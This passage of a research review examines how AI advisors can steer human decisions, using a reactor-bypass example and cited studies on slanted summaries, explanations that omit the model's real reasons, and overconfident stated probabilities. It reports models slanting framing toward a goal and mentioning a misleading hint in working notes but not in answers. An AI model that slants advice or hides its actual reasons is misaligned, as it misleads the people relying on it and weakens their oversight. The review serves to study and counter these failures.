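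The models included 99.6% of adverse facts under the neutral instruction and still included 98.5% when they had a goal. A mean ordering score of 0.106 is roughly equivalent to switching one of the nine pairs in each scenario so that the favourable fact comes first. The framing score is equivalent to changing one mention in five from neutral wording to wording that helps the goal. In one pair of summaries, a maximum yearly cost of $8,900 became "just $8,900", and a rule excluding most care outside the insurer's network became an "emergency safety net".

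Scores averaged over the five measures ranged from 0.042 for GPT-5.4 Mini to 0.114 for DeepSeek v4 with its reasoning mode on. Neither larger size nor a reasoning mode reliably reduced the slant. It was strongest in media, workplace and finance scenarios and close to zero in law for most models. JANUS has no scenarios about industrial safety, so it is hard to say whether a plant advisor's slant would be close to zero, as in law, or stronger, as in finance.

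Only the neutral instruction included a sentence limiting models to the facts provided. Removing that sentence lowered two models' ordering scores from 0.092 to 0.071 and from 0.085 to 0.055, so this difference between the instructions accounts for part of the ordering effect but not all of it. When Giannouris and colleagues added an instruction not to soften or amplify any fact, framing scores fell from 0.185 to 0.065 in one small model and from 0.234 to 0.087 in another. A plant could easily add such a sentence to its advisor's instructions, but some slant would probably remain.

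JANUS came closest to measuring an effect on readers when two annotators compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which summary in each pair had been written with a goal. They picked that summary as giving too favourable an impression in 56% of judgments on the highest-scoring pairs and 14% on the lowest-scoring ones. The low selection scores may not carry over to a real plant, because a model given six facts can easily mention them all, whereas a plant advisor has to choose from hundreds of measurements.

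### How presentation changes decisions

Summaries can change a text's tone or emphasis even without a goal. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarise product reviews and news interviews. The summary's overall tone (positive, negative or neutral) differed from the original's in 21.86% of cases, and 5.94% of summaries gave too much weight to the original's opening. The models were small or old, so current ones may do better.

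A later version of the study also tested readers. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary than after reading the original review. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* gives the underlying figures: 70 people said they would buy in 52% of cases after reading the originals and 84% after reading the summaries, a gap of 32 percentage points. The researchers had picked reviews with extreme conclusions, and nobody bought anything, so the gap for ordinary purchases could be much smaller.

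The wording of advice can also influence professionals. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to read about mental health emergencies and decide whether to send medical help or the police. Some saw advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased to suggest the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the advice was worded as a recommendation to call the police, the odds that clinicians did so were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men. When the same output appeared only as a flag for risk of violence, there was no clear difference.

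This suggests that an advisor should describe the situation without making a recommendation. But *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from a study of 228 critical care physicians. The physicians treated difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with AI advice in one of three forms. A panel of experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

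| Form of the advice | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| No advice | 47.1% | – |

Among the three forms of advice, the only statistically clear difference was between a recommendation and options to avoid. None of the three differed clearly from no advice. Physicians did surprisingly well with a recommendation, even though it was usually poor. They seem to have treated it as a starting point, and when it was bad they often moved to a neighbouring dose of fluids or blood-pressure drugs. Physicians given several options to consider tended to pick one of them, whether the options were good or bad.

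The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. Participants in the police experiment could only follow the advice or reject it, whereas physicians in the sepsis experiment had about fifteen treatments to choose from and could adjust the advice. A bypass request is closer to the police experiment, but an advisory could make it more like the sepsis one by mentioning smaller steps, such as testing the sensor before anyone touches the trip.

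The largest study, *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), was an experiment covering more than 10,000 visits to a Chinese hospital, in which randomly chosen patients got access to a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot attached cautions to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of legal liability. Access to the chatbot reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share that included a test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Only 17% of the patients with access used it, and among them the estimated effects were about six times as large.

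The chatbot never communicated with the physicians who made these decisions. Patients brought them its advice, much as the reactor operator brings the advisor's case to the shift supervisor, and the effect was concentrated among physicians who said they were open to patients' views. The experiment varied access to the chatbot but not its wording, so it can't separate the effect of the cautions from other effects of consulting a chatbot, though both changes were in the direction the chatbot advised.

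### Is any presentation neutral?

Tversky and Kahneman compared frames to viewpoints on a landscape. Which of two mountains looks taller can depend on where a person stands, and every view is from somewhere. Any description of the reactor decision also has a frame. "We lose the batch" and "nobody gets hurt" may both accurately describe staying shut down, and an advisory that omits both hides what is at stake.

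Researchers therefore measure slant against a chosen baseline, and each baseline has a weakness. Alessa and colleagues used the tone of the source text. In one of their examples, a review praises a tablet, lists its faults and ends with the customer returning it. A model labelled the review neutral and its summary negative, so the summary counted as a change of framing. But a negative summary of a disappointed customer's review seems fair.

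JANUS instead compares each model with itself under a neutral instruction. This cancels out differences in style, but also any slant present in both versions. The hospital chatbot had no stated goal, so its caution about medicines would be part of the baseline and could score zero.

Giving both sides equal space is no better a general rule. The neutral reactor advisory scored −0.21 on emphasis only because the objections take longer to state, and padding the favourable facts would not make it fairer. If five tests had shown that the sensor was broken and one old record listed it as working, an even split would mislead the operator. Correcting one slant can also worsen another. When Alessa and colleagues gave the beginning, middle and end of a review equal space, one model's summaries covered more of the text, but the share of summaries that overweighted the opening rose from 7.0% to 15.1%.

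As a workable baseline, a plant's engineers could agree on a format for bypass requests before any trip happens. It could list the facts that every request must include, fix their order, and describe the consequences of a wrong bypass and of a needless shutdown in the same terms. The format would still have a slant, but the slant would be constant and open to inspection, and the engineers would have written it without knowing which decision a particular case would favor. They could check the wording by describing the same case to operators in training, once in terms of losses and once in terms of gains. If the operators' decisions change, the advisory should show both descriptions.

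### Can software detect one-sided selection?

Scoring every advisory by hand would be slow, so a plant would probably use a language model as a judge. Such judges are good at checking text against a list of facts. Giannouris and colleagues used a small model to decide which of the six facts each sentence expressed, and it matched a human check on 587 of 600 decisions. It missed 11 of the 65 facts the human found and wrongly reported two. When the judge misses a fact, the advisory appears to have omitted it, so this judge is more likely to raise a false alarm than to overlook a real omission.

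Wording is harder to judge. The same model's framing decisions matched the human's in 79 of 100 cases. Of the 33 mentions the model marked as helping the goal, the human marked 25 the same way. When a larger model from another developer was the judge, the framing scores of two tested models rose from 0.185 to 0.294 and from 0.234 to 0.315. Both judges' scores showed a slant, but its size differed, so a plant should not compare scores from different judges.

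A judge that isn't given a list to check has to recognise for itself that the evidence is mixed, and judges often fail at this. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave judges 150 claims that a fact-checking dataset had labelled as having conflicting evidence. The instructions offered "conflicting" as a verdict and explained when to use it. A panel of three judges still returned a one-sided verdict on 18.7% of the claims, and four single judges did so on 21.3% to 48.0%. Nobody independently confirmed the dataset's labels, so some of these verdicts may have been reasonable. A judge that gives one-sided verdicts on mixed evidence could easily pass a one-sided advisory as accurate.

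When Xu asked the judges in a fresh conversation whether the evidence had two sides, two of them said yes for about two thirds of the claims they had got wrong. A plant could therefore show a judge the raw evidence first, ask for the strongest facts on each side, and then check whether the advisory includes them.

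## Explanations that support only the recommendation

Advisors usually give reasons for what they recommend. The operator needs those reasons mainly to catch wrong recommendations. If the advisor were always right, a recommendation without reasons, such as "request a bypass", would be enough. A good explanation should therefore look different to the operator when the advice is bad.

An explanation can fail by being selective, giving the reasons for a recommendation but leaving out those against it. It can also be unfaithful, giving reasons that did not produce the recommendation. Suppose the advisor recommends a bypass because the operator has complained about the sensor all week, but its message cites only the sudden jump in the reading. The operator can confirm that the jump happened, but doing so doesn't test the real reason for the advice.

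### Do models state their real reasons?

Researchers often test faithfulness by planting a hint in a question, such as a note that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, a faithful explanation should mention the hint. In 2025, Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. These rates depend partly on how the researcher marks the answers. Three automatic methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases.

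Those rates cover the model's working notes, which an operator may never see. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), compares the notes with the final answers in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, the notes mentioned the hint but the answer did not. Both mentioned it in 32.4%, and neither did in 11.8%. Young searched for keywords such as "professor" and "previously", a crude method that misses paraphrases. Models were fairly open about deferring to a professor, but when they had followed an earlier answer, they admitted it only in the notes in 72.2% of cases. An advisor that diagnosed a sensor fault at 2 a.m. might therefore repeat the diagnosis at 3:10 partly because it had already made it, but cite only the temperature trend.

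Another test removes the stated reasons to see whether the answer changes. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave six mostly small models 150 medical exam questions and asked for the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then deleted the concepts from the question one at a time. Only 23.3% of the cited concepts were necessary for the answer. This probably makes the models look worse than they are, because a doctor who relied on three symptoms of the same disease would also keep the diagnosis if one were removed. Redundant clues may also explain why a smaller share of the cited concepts was necessary for correct answers (21.2%) than for wrong ones (39.8%), since easy questions tend to have more such clues.

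Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked instead whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. A model might say whether a patient has heart disease and why, and the observer would then guess its answer for a patient who differs in one or two details. The observers were five other language models. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

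(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the score is 0.1 / 0.3, or about 33%. Scores ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models. A model's own explanations helped observers more than explanations from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some access to their own reasons.

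However, about 7% of explanations from the leading models in the study led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

Larger models may give more faithful explanations. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own verdict on it would change. Each doubling in model size was associated with a 12-point rise in successful edits. Mayne and colleagues, however, found no clear trend with size among proprietary models. Stated reasoning also tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, according to the research summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026).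 A diagnosis that takes several steps may therefore come with more faithful reasons than an easy one.

Explanations that begin "I would change my advice if" are popular, but they can be wrong. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), models asked for the smallest change that would flip their answer usually named one that didn't flip it. When they were free to propose any change, it nearly always worked but was much larger than necessary. An advisor might say it would withdraw its recommendation if the second thermometer passed 168 °C, and still recommend the bypass at 170 °C. Engineers could test such a claim by changing the reading and asking again.

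### Do explanations improve decisions?

Even a faithful explanation helps only if people use it to tell good advice from bad. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered factual questions with help from an AI. Participants often agreed with wrong answers, probably because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

| What accompanied the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
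|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. They also made people less curious. After a correct answer with no links, 71% of participants had a follow-up question when there was no explanation, compared with 28% when there was one.

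In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations made people more inclined to follow the advice, whether or not it was correct. Their decisions also became more accurate on average, probably because the AI was usually right. Some participants also saw separate assessments based on the car's photographs and its specifications. When the two agreed, people followed the advice more, although the researchers had designed the study so that agreement did not predict accuracy. When the two disagreed, people's decisions didn't change. Agreement is often informative in practice, but an operator who reads that three signs all point to a sensor fault should still ask whether the signs are independent.

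Explaining a wrong recommendation can mislead people more than the recommendation alone. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), before and after feedback from an AI. Labelling a false headline as true raised belief in it by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by a further 0.32. For true headlines labelled false, the label lowered belief by 1.72 points and the explanation lowered it by another 0.72. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better protected. However, participants believed false headlines less when the explanation didn't logically support the label.

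In this experiment, the researchers generated the explanations by asking GPT-3, an old model, to complete sentences such as "This is TRUE because". The misleading explanations in the factual-question study also came from asking a chatbot why the wrong answer was correct. If a model can argue fluently for either side, the operator learns very little from seeing it argue for one.

Explanations can reduce overreliance, meaning acceptance of wrong advice, when they make the advice easy to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues showed this in five studies with 731 people, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). Participants had to find the true exit of a maze with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. The highlighting made no difference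 in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest ones, which were hard to solve unaided. In further studies, overreliance fell more when explanations were easier to check, and it also fell when participants were paid more for accuracy.

In the reactor case, the operator can check "the reading rose 16 degrees in three seconds" by glancing at the trend, much as a person can quickly check the highlighted route in a maze. "The pattern is typical of a failing sensor" is much harder to check. A maze explanation also contains the whole argument, whereas a selective explanation can leave out the main objection even if every sentence in it passes a check.

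Explanations may replace checking. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 16 hospital staff, most of them experienced shift planners, wore eye-tracking glasses while reviewing AI suggestions for changing a shift plan. When the suggestions came with explanations, the median share of looking time spent on the plan itself fell from 71.2% to 63.5%, and the share spent on the advice rose from 18.8% to 23.7%. Participants accepted about as many suggestions with explanations (4.50 out of six) as without (4.44). Rollwagen and colleagues concluded that the explanations had substituted for independent checking and served as reassurance.

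That conclusion is plausible but goes a little beyond the data. Extra text takes time to read, so the plan's share of looking time would fall even if people checked the plan just as carefully. The study found no reliable change in the absolute time spent on the plan. The explanations were only a few words long, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and three participants never noticed them. The study also measured how much advice people accepted, but not whether the advice was good.

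Reasons also affect which advisor people want to consult. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people and showed them three AI advisors discussing everyday moral dilemmas. One advisor shared only the decision that the person's values favoured, one shared the values but recommended the opposite decision, and one shared both. People most often chose to consult the advisor that shared their values but not their decision (40% of choices). This preference weakened when they considered giving the advisors new tasks. The share who wanted no advisor rose from 12% when choosing one to consult to 38% when choosing one to act on their behalf.

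The experiment suggests that an advisor who gives the right kind of reasons can appeal even to someone who would reject its conclusion. A cautious operator might listen more readily to a case for bypassing the trip if it began with the dangers of a restart. However, the experiment did not test whether people follow wrong advice, and it used moral dilemmas, which no measurement can settle.

### Should silence count as bad news?

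Economists have an argument that selective explanation shouldn't work at all. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that if a seller could prove a product's quality but stays silent, buyers should assume the worst.

Suppose a maintenance record scores the evidence for a sensor fault from 1 (very weak) to 5 (very strong), with each score equally likely. The advisor favours a bypass. It can reveal the score or stay silent, but it cannot lie. If the operator treated silence as an average score of 3, an advisor with a 4 or 5 would reveal it. Silence would then mean 1, 2 or 3, which averages 2, so an advisor with a 3 would reveal it too. That leaves 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so the advisor would reveal a 2 as well. Only a score of 1 stays hidden, so the operator can read silence as a 1.

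The argument assumes that the advisor has the record and that the operator knows it does. Revealing the score must not itself be a burden, and false scores must be impossible or easy to expose. The operator must also know which way the advisor leans and follow the reasoning through.

At the reactor, the operator often can't tell what the advisor knows. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that the advisor has seen the record. Silence may now be innocent, and advisors holding a 1 or 2 can hide among those that know nothing. The average score behind silence is then

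(0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) / 0.7 ≈ 2.6.

An advisor holding a 1 or a 2 does better to hide it, because both are below 2.6, but an advisor holding a 3 still does better to reveal it. Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, published this version of the argument in 1985. In this version, even a perfectly rational operator overestimates the evidence whenever the advisor is hiding something.

A real operator who has never wondered where the second thermometer sits won't notice that the message doesn't mention it. Short messages leave out most facts anyway, so an omission is weak evidence of a motive. People also seem slow to draw the inference. Few sellers drew it in the land-sale experiment by Rogers and colleagues.

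An agreed format for bypass requests can restore the missing premise by requiring the advisor to state each thermometer's position or write "not known". The operator then doesn't have to guess what an omission means, and engineers can check afterwards whether the advisor had the information.

### Remedies

The smallest change is to have the advisor add the strongest case against its recommendation. This keeps the advice short, and there is some indirect evidence that people use contrary information when they see it. In the factual-question study, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One, for example, put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, then gave population figures that imply about half. Participants answered more accurately when they saw these contradictory explanations. But an advisor that favours a bypass may choose a weak objection,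 so it would be better to have a separate model write the case against a bypass without being shown the recommendation.

A more radical remedy is to drop the recommendation. Miller proposed this approach, called "evaluative AI", in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The operator chooses which hypotheses to examine, and the system supplies evidence for and against each one without having to recommend one. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this with the usual "recommend and defend" approach, which may push people to accept or reject the advice outright.

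Tests of evaluative AI have had mixed results. In two experiments, *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) found that it led to more accurate decisions and less overreliance than a recommendation with an explanation, although people also rejected good advice slightly more often. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) added a group with no AI and a group that got both a recommendation and the evidence. It found no significant improvement in decisions, and participants made little use of the evidence. The sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues is another reason for caution, because physicians given a single recommendation did no worse than those given options.

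Links to raw data have the most encouraging result of the three. In the factual-question study, links alone raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10 points. Adding an explanation cancelled most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers. However, people opened a link in only about a quarter of cases, and an advisor that picks its own links can be as selective with them as with its sentences. For example, it could link to the temperature trend but to nothing that shows the operator where the second thermometer is.

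For the reactor, a plant could combine evaluative AI with links. *From Evidence to Decision* used a measure called weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of a ratio. The ratio is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The table below gives the ratios without the logarithm, using invented probabilities. A ratio above 1 favours a sensor fault, and one below 1 favours real overheating.

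| Observation | Probability if the sensor is faulty | Probability if the vessel is overheating | Ratio | Where to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading rose 16 degrees in three seconds | 0.30 | 0.01 | 30 | Temperature trend |
| Second thermometer, beside the cooling coil, shows 163 °C | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | Instrument diagram |
| Pressure unchanged | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3 | Pressure trend |
| Sensor passed a test two weeks ago | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.5 | Maintenance log |

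Below the table, the message would state that nothing will stop the feed automatically during a bypass and that a technician can test the sensor first.

This layout makes it hard to overlook the thermometer's position, which the earlier advisories left out. An operator who didn't know the position might think the thermometer had only a 0.10 chance of showing 163 °C in an overheating vessel. The ratio would then be 9 instead of 1.5, overstating the strength of the evidence by a factor of six.

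The evidence as a whole still favours a sensor fault. The operator and the supervisor have to judge whether it is strong enough to justify a bypass, given how often such sensors fail and how bad a mistake would be. The probabilities should come from engineers and plant records, because a language model could reintroduce the same slant by making up numbers. An operator using this format may sometimes turn down a justified bypass. That seems acceptable when the alternative is to feed an overheating reactor, although a needless shutdown also leads to a risky restart.

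## Stated confidence and how to present uncertainty

Even a good table of evidence may not show the operator how sure the advisor is. If the advisor doesn't state its confidence, the operator will guess it from the message's tone. This matters because nobody can check everything at 3:10 a.m., so the operator chooses what to check based partly on how confident the advisor seems.

### How readers judge an advisor's confidence

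*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an AI's answer when different phrases introduced it. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 88% for "I'm sure it's". Similar phrases could also have very different rates, such as 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so some of that gap may be noise.

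The phrase "I would answer it's" also got 68%, though it expresses no particular confidence. Readers seem to treat an answer with no stated confidence as a fairly confident one. This makes sense between people, who tend to hesitate or hedge when they are unsure. But a language model can write just as smoothly when it is guessing, so "The temperature sensor has failed" may sound more certain than is justified.

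Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' internal confidence, meaning the probability a model computed for its answer, with people's estimates of the chance that the answer was right. The 301 participants in their experiments made these estimates after reading a model's explanation. They generally overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

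Readers were also poor at telling which answers to doubt. When one right answer and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. Readers' estimates were higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Longer explanations raised readers' confidence without helping them separate right answers from wrong ones. The models, such as GPT-3.5, were old, but people probably still read long explanations in much the same way.

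### Calibration and the Brier score

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example of calibration, a model that is right on 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% probability.

The Brier score is the average squared error, as in the example of forecasting the restart. For n recommendations it is

(1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the stated probability that recommendation i is right, and yᵢ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better.

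Suppose an advisor gives 200 recommendations, says it is 95% sure of each one, and is right on 160. Each right recommendation adds (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025, and each wrong one adds (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025. The score is

(160 × 0.0025 + 40 × 0.9025) / 200 = 0.1825.

If it had said 80% each time, the score would have been

(160 × 0.04 + 40 × 0.64) / 200 = 0.16.

An operator who believed the 95% would expect 10 bad recommendations in the 200, but there are 40.

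No other fixed number would have beaten 80%. If the true chance of being right is q and the advisor states p, its expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term on the right depends only on how predictable the question is. The second is a penalty for stating the wrong probability, and it is zero only when p equals q. Here the penalty is (0.95 − 0.80)² = 0.0225, which is the difference between the two scores. Statisticians call this kind of score a proper scoring rule, because the best strategy is to state one's real belief.

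An advisor that says 80% every time is calibrated, but it doesn't help the operator find the 40 bad recommendations. Suppose it instead sorted the 200 into two halves, saying 95% for one and being right on 95 of those, and saying 65% for the other and being right on 65. It would still be right 160 times, but its score would fall to 0.1375. The operator would also know that 35 of the 40 mistakes were in the second half.

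### Do models know how sure they should be?

Some models can state useful probabilities, at least on short questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-option questions, with lower scores being better. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875. The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing.

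Overconfidence tends to be worst on hard questions. Michael and colleagues found that 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. In one task, the models guessed how long a person would live, given the person's sex and current age. When the guess had to be within one year, their stated confidence was 34.2% and the real chance of success was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, their stated confidence was 80.5% and the real chance was 92.0%. This matters for a plant because operators most need advice on the trips that are hard to diagnose.

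Calibration in more recent models depends heavily on the task. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had the same model look for answers in a folder full of irrelevant documents. The model claimed at least 90% confidence on nearly all its answers. For those answers, its average confidence was 98.4%, but its accuracy was 81.4%. The automatic grader sometimes rejected correct answers in unexpected formats, so the true gap is probably smaller.

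The gap was far larger in mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked the Ultra version of GPT-5.6 Sol to choose unsolved conjectures that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. Its average forecast on the 87 suitable ones was 61.7%, but it solved nine (10.3%). Its forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50% every time. The ranking was still useful, because the model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or more and 5 of the other 70.

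Models can also err in opposite directions on the same task. When *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) had models identify who wrote various texts, Claude models were underconfident, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 43% confidence and was right 5% of the time. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of six models guessing which author was a teenager, found that for five of the models, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or tended to be higher on wrong answers. A plant therefore can't rely on a calibration figure from a published benchmark. It needs its own record of the probabilities the advisor stated for process faults and what the technicians later found.

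### Internal and stated confidence

A model can express uncertainty poorly even when its internal signals of uncertainty are good. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) uses the term "faithful uncertainty" for a match between the doubt a model expresses and its internal doubt. Calibration instead compares stated confidence with the facts. A model that is internally certain of a false claim and states it with certainty is faithful but badly calibrated.

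According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, even though their internal signals distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated confidence to a small group of internal components that respond to the chosen answer largely regardless of whether it is correct. Michael and colleagues point out that training for approval may add to the problem if people prefer assured answers.

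Hedging words might still be useful if each model used them consistently, since operators could learn what "probably" means from a particular advisor. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this consistency. They estimated a model's internal confidence by asking it the same question several times and counting how often the new answers contradicted the original. They calculated the average internal confidence behind each phrase and checked whether it held for other questions. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on new questions of the same kind and 0.26 on different kinds. An operator who had learned what "probably" means in the advisor's reports on pumps could therefore misread it in a report on sensors.

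A plant could ask its advisor for ten diagnoses instead of one. If six attribute the problem to the sensor and four to the vessel, the operator should know that. But all ten could agree and still be wrong. If the data summary leaves out the second thermometer's position, every diagnosis will be based on the same incomplete information.

### Does expressing doubt improve decisions?

Doubt should reduce overreliance, but it can increase underreliance, which is the rejection of good advice. The phrases from *Relying on the Unreliable* show the trade-off. Suppose an advisor makes 200 recommendations, is right on 160, and uses the same phrase every time. If operators followed its advice at the rates in that study, the results would be:

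| Phrase | Wrong recommendations followed, out of 40 | Right recommendations not followed, out of 160 |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure it's" | 35 | 19 |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 27 | 51 |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 2 | 154 |

A constant hedge only exchanges one kind of mistake for the other. The same goes for a permanent warning that AI can make mistakes.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a trial of warnings in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities from images. Some saw a permanent disclaimer, some saw uncertain words highlighted, and some got advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each method reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task, but the methods generally did not make people better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice. In some groups, people became more confident after a poor choice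 about whether to rely on the AI.

First-person expressions of doubt, such as "I am not sure", do influence readers. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 research by Kim and others, which found that first-person doubt can reduce overreliance when people look up facts. Steyvers and colleagues found that readers' confidence was lowest with "I am not sure", higher with "I am somewhat sure", and highest with "I am sure".

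Steyvers and colleagues then picked out the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, readers were better at judging which answers were likely to be right, but their final answers were no more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects they were asked about. They kept the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they changed it, their new answer was right only 33% of the time. Learning that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much if the reader has nothing better to replace it with. A plant operator knows more about the reactor than those participants knew about their exam questions, and can send someone to check the sensor.

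Giving people details about an AI's uncertainty can also have unexpected effects. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the AI more often. Marking it on the relations between pieces of information made them click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the marks instead. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were slightly more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but explaining the uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

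### When the advisor declines to advise

An advisor can also abstain by saying that it has no recommendation to make. Current models do this less often than they should. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers but not abstentions, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of questions correctly and scored 46 on the overall index, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It therefore answered about 22% of questions incorrectly and abstained on only about 10%.

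Wolczynski and colleagues studied how abstention affects the people who receive the advice. They recruited 600 people for a preregistered experiment, meaning they fixed the main analysis in advance, and analysed the 455 who passed their checks. Participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two good options and at least two bad ones. Participants chose an option, saw a message from the AI, and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they had been right.

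One group got advice every time. The researchers told the other group beforehand that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help. For that group, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two of the decisions from the third to the sixth, which the researchers had actually chosen at random. All the advice given was sound. The main outcome was how often people switched to the AI's recommendation in the last two decisions, when both groups got advice.

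| How participants rated their own financial skill | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% ("experts") | 38.2% accepted | 53.3% accepted |
| Everyone else | 73.4% accepted | 68.1% accepted |

The two groups' responses differed by a statistically significant amount, but the fall among the non-experts was not significant by itself. How skilled people thought they were predicted how they responded to abstention, but the accuracy of their first answers didn't.

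Abstention seems to have worked by preventing a decline in how often experts accepted advice. When their first answer was wrong, experts who always got advice accepted it 56.7% of the time early in the experiment and 41.4% later. Among those who had experienced an abstention, the rate rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. Wolczynski and colleagues think the reason is that judging each piece of advice is tiring. Experts in the abstention group did report about 20% less mental burden, but in the statistical model this accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point difference.

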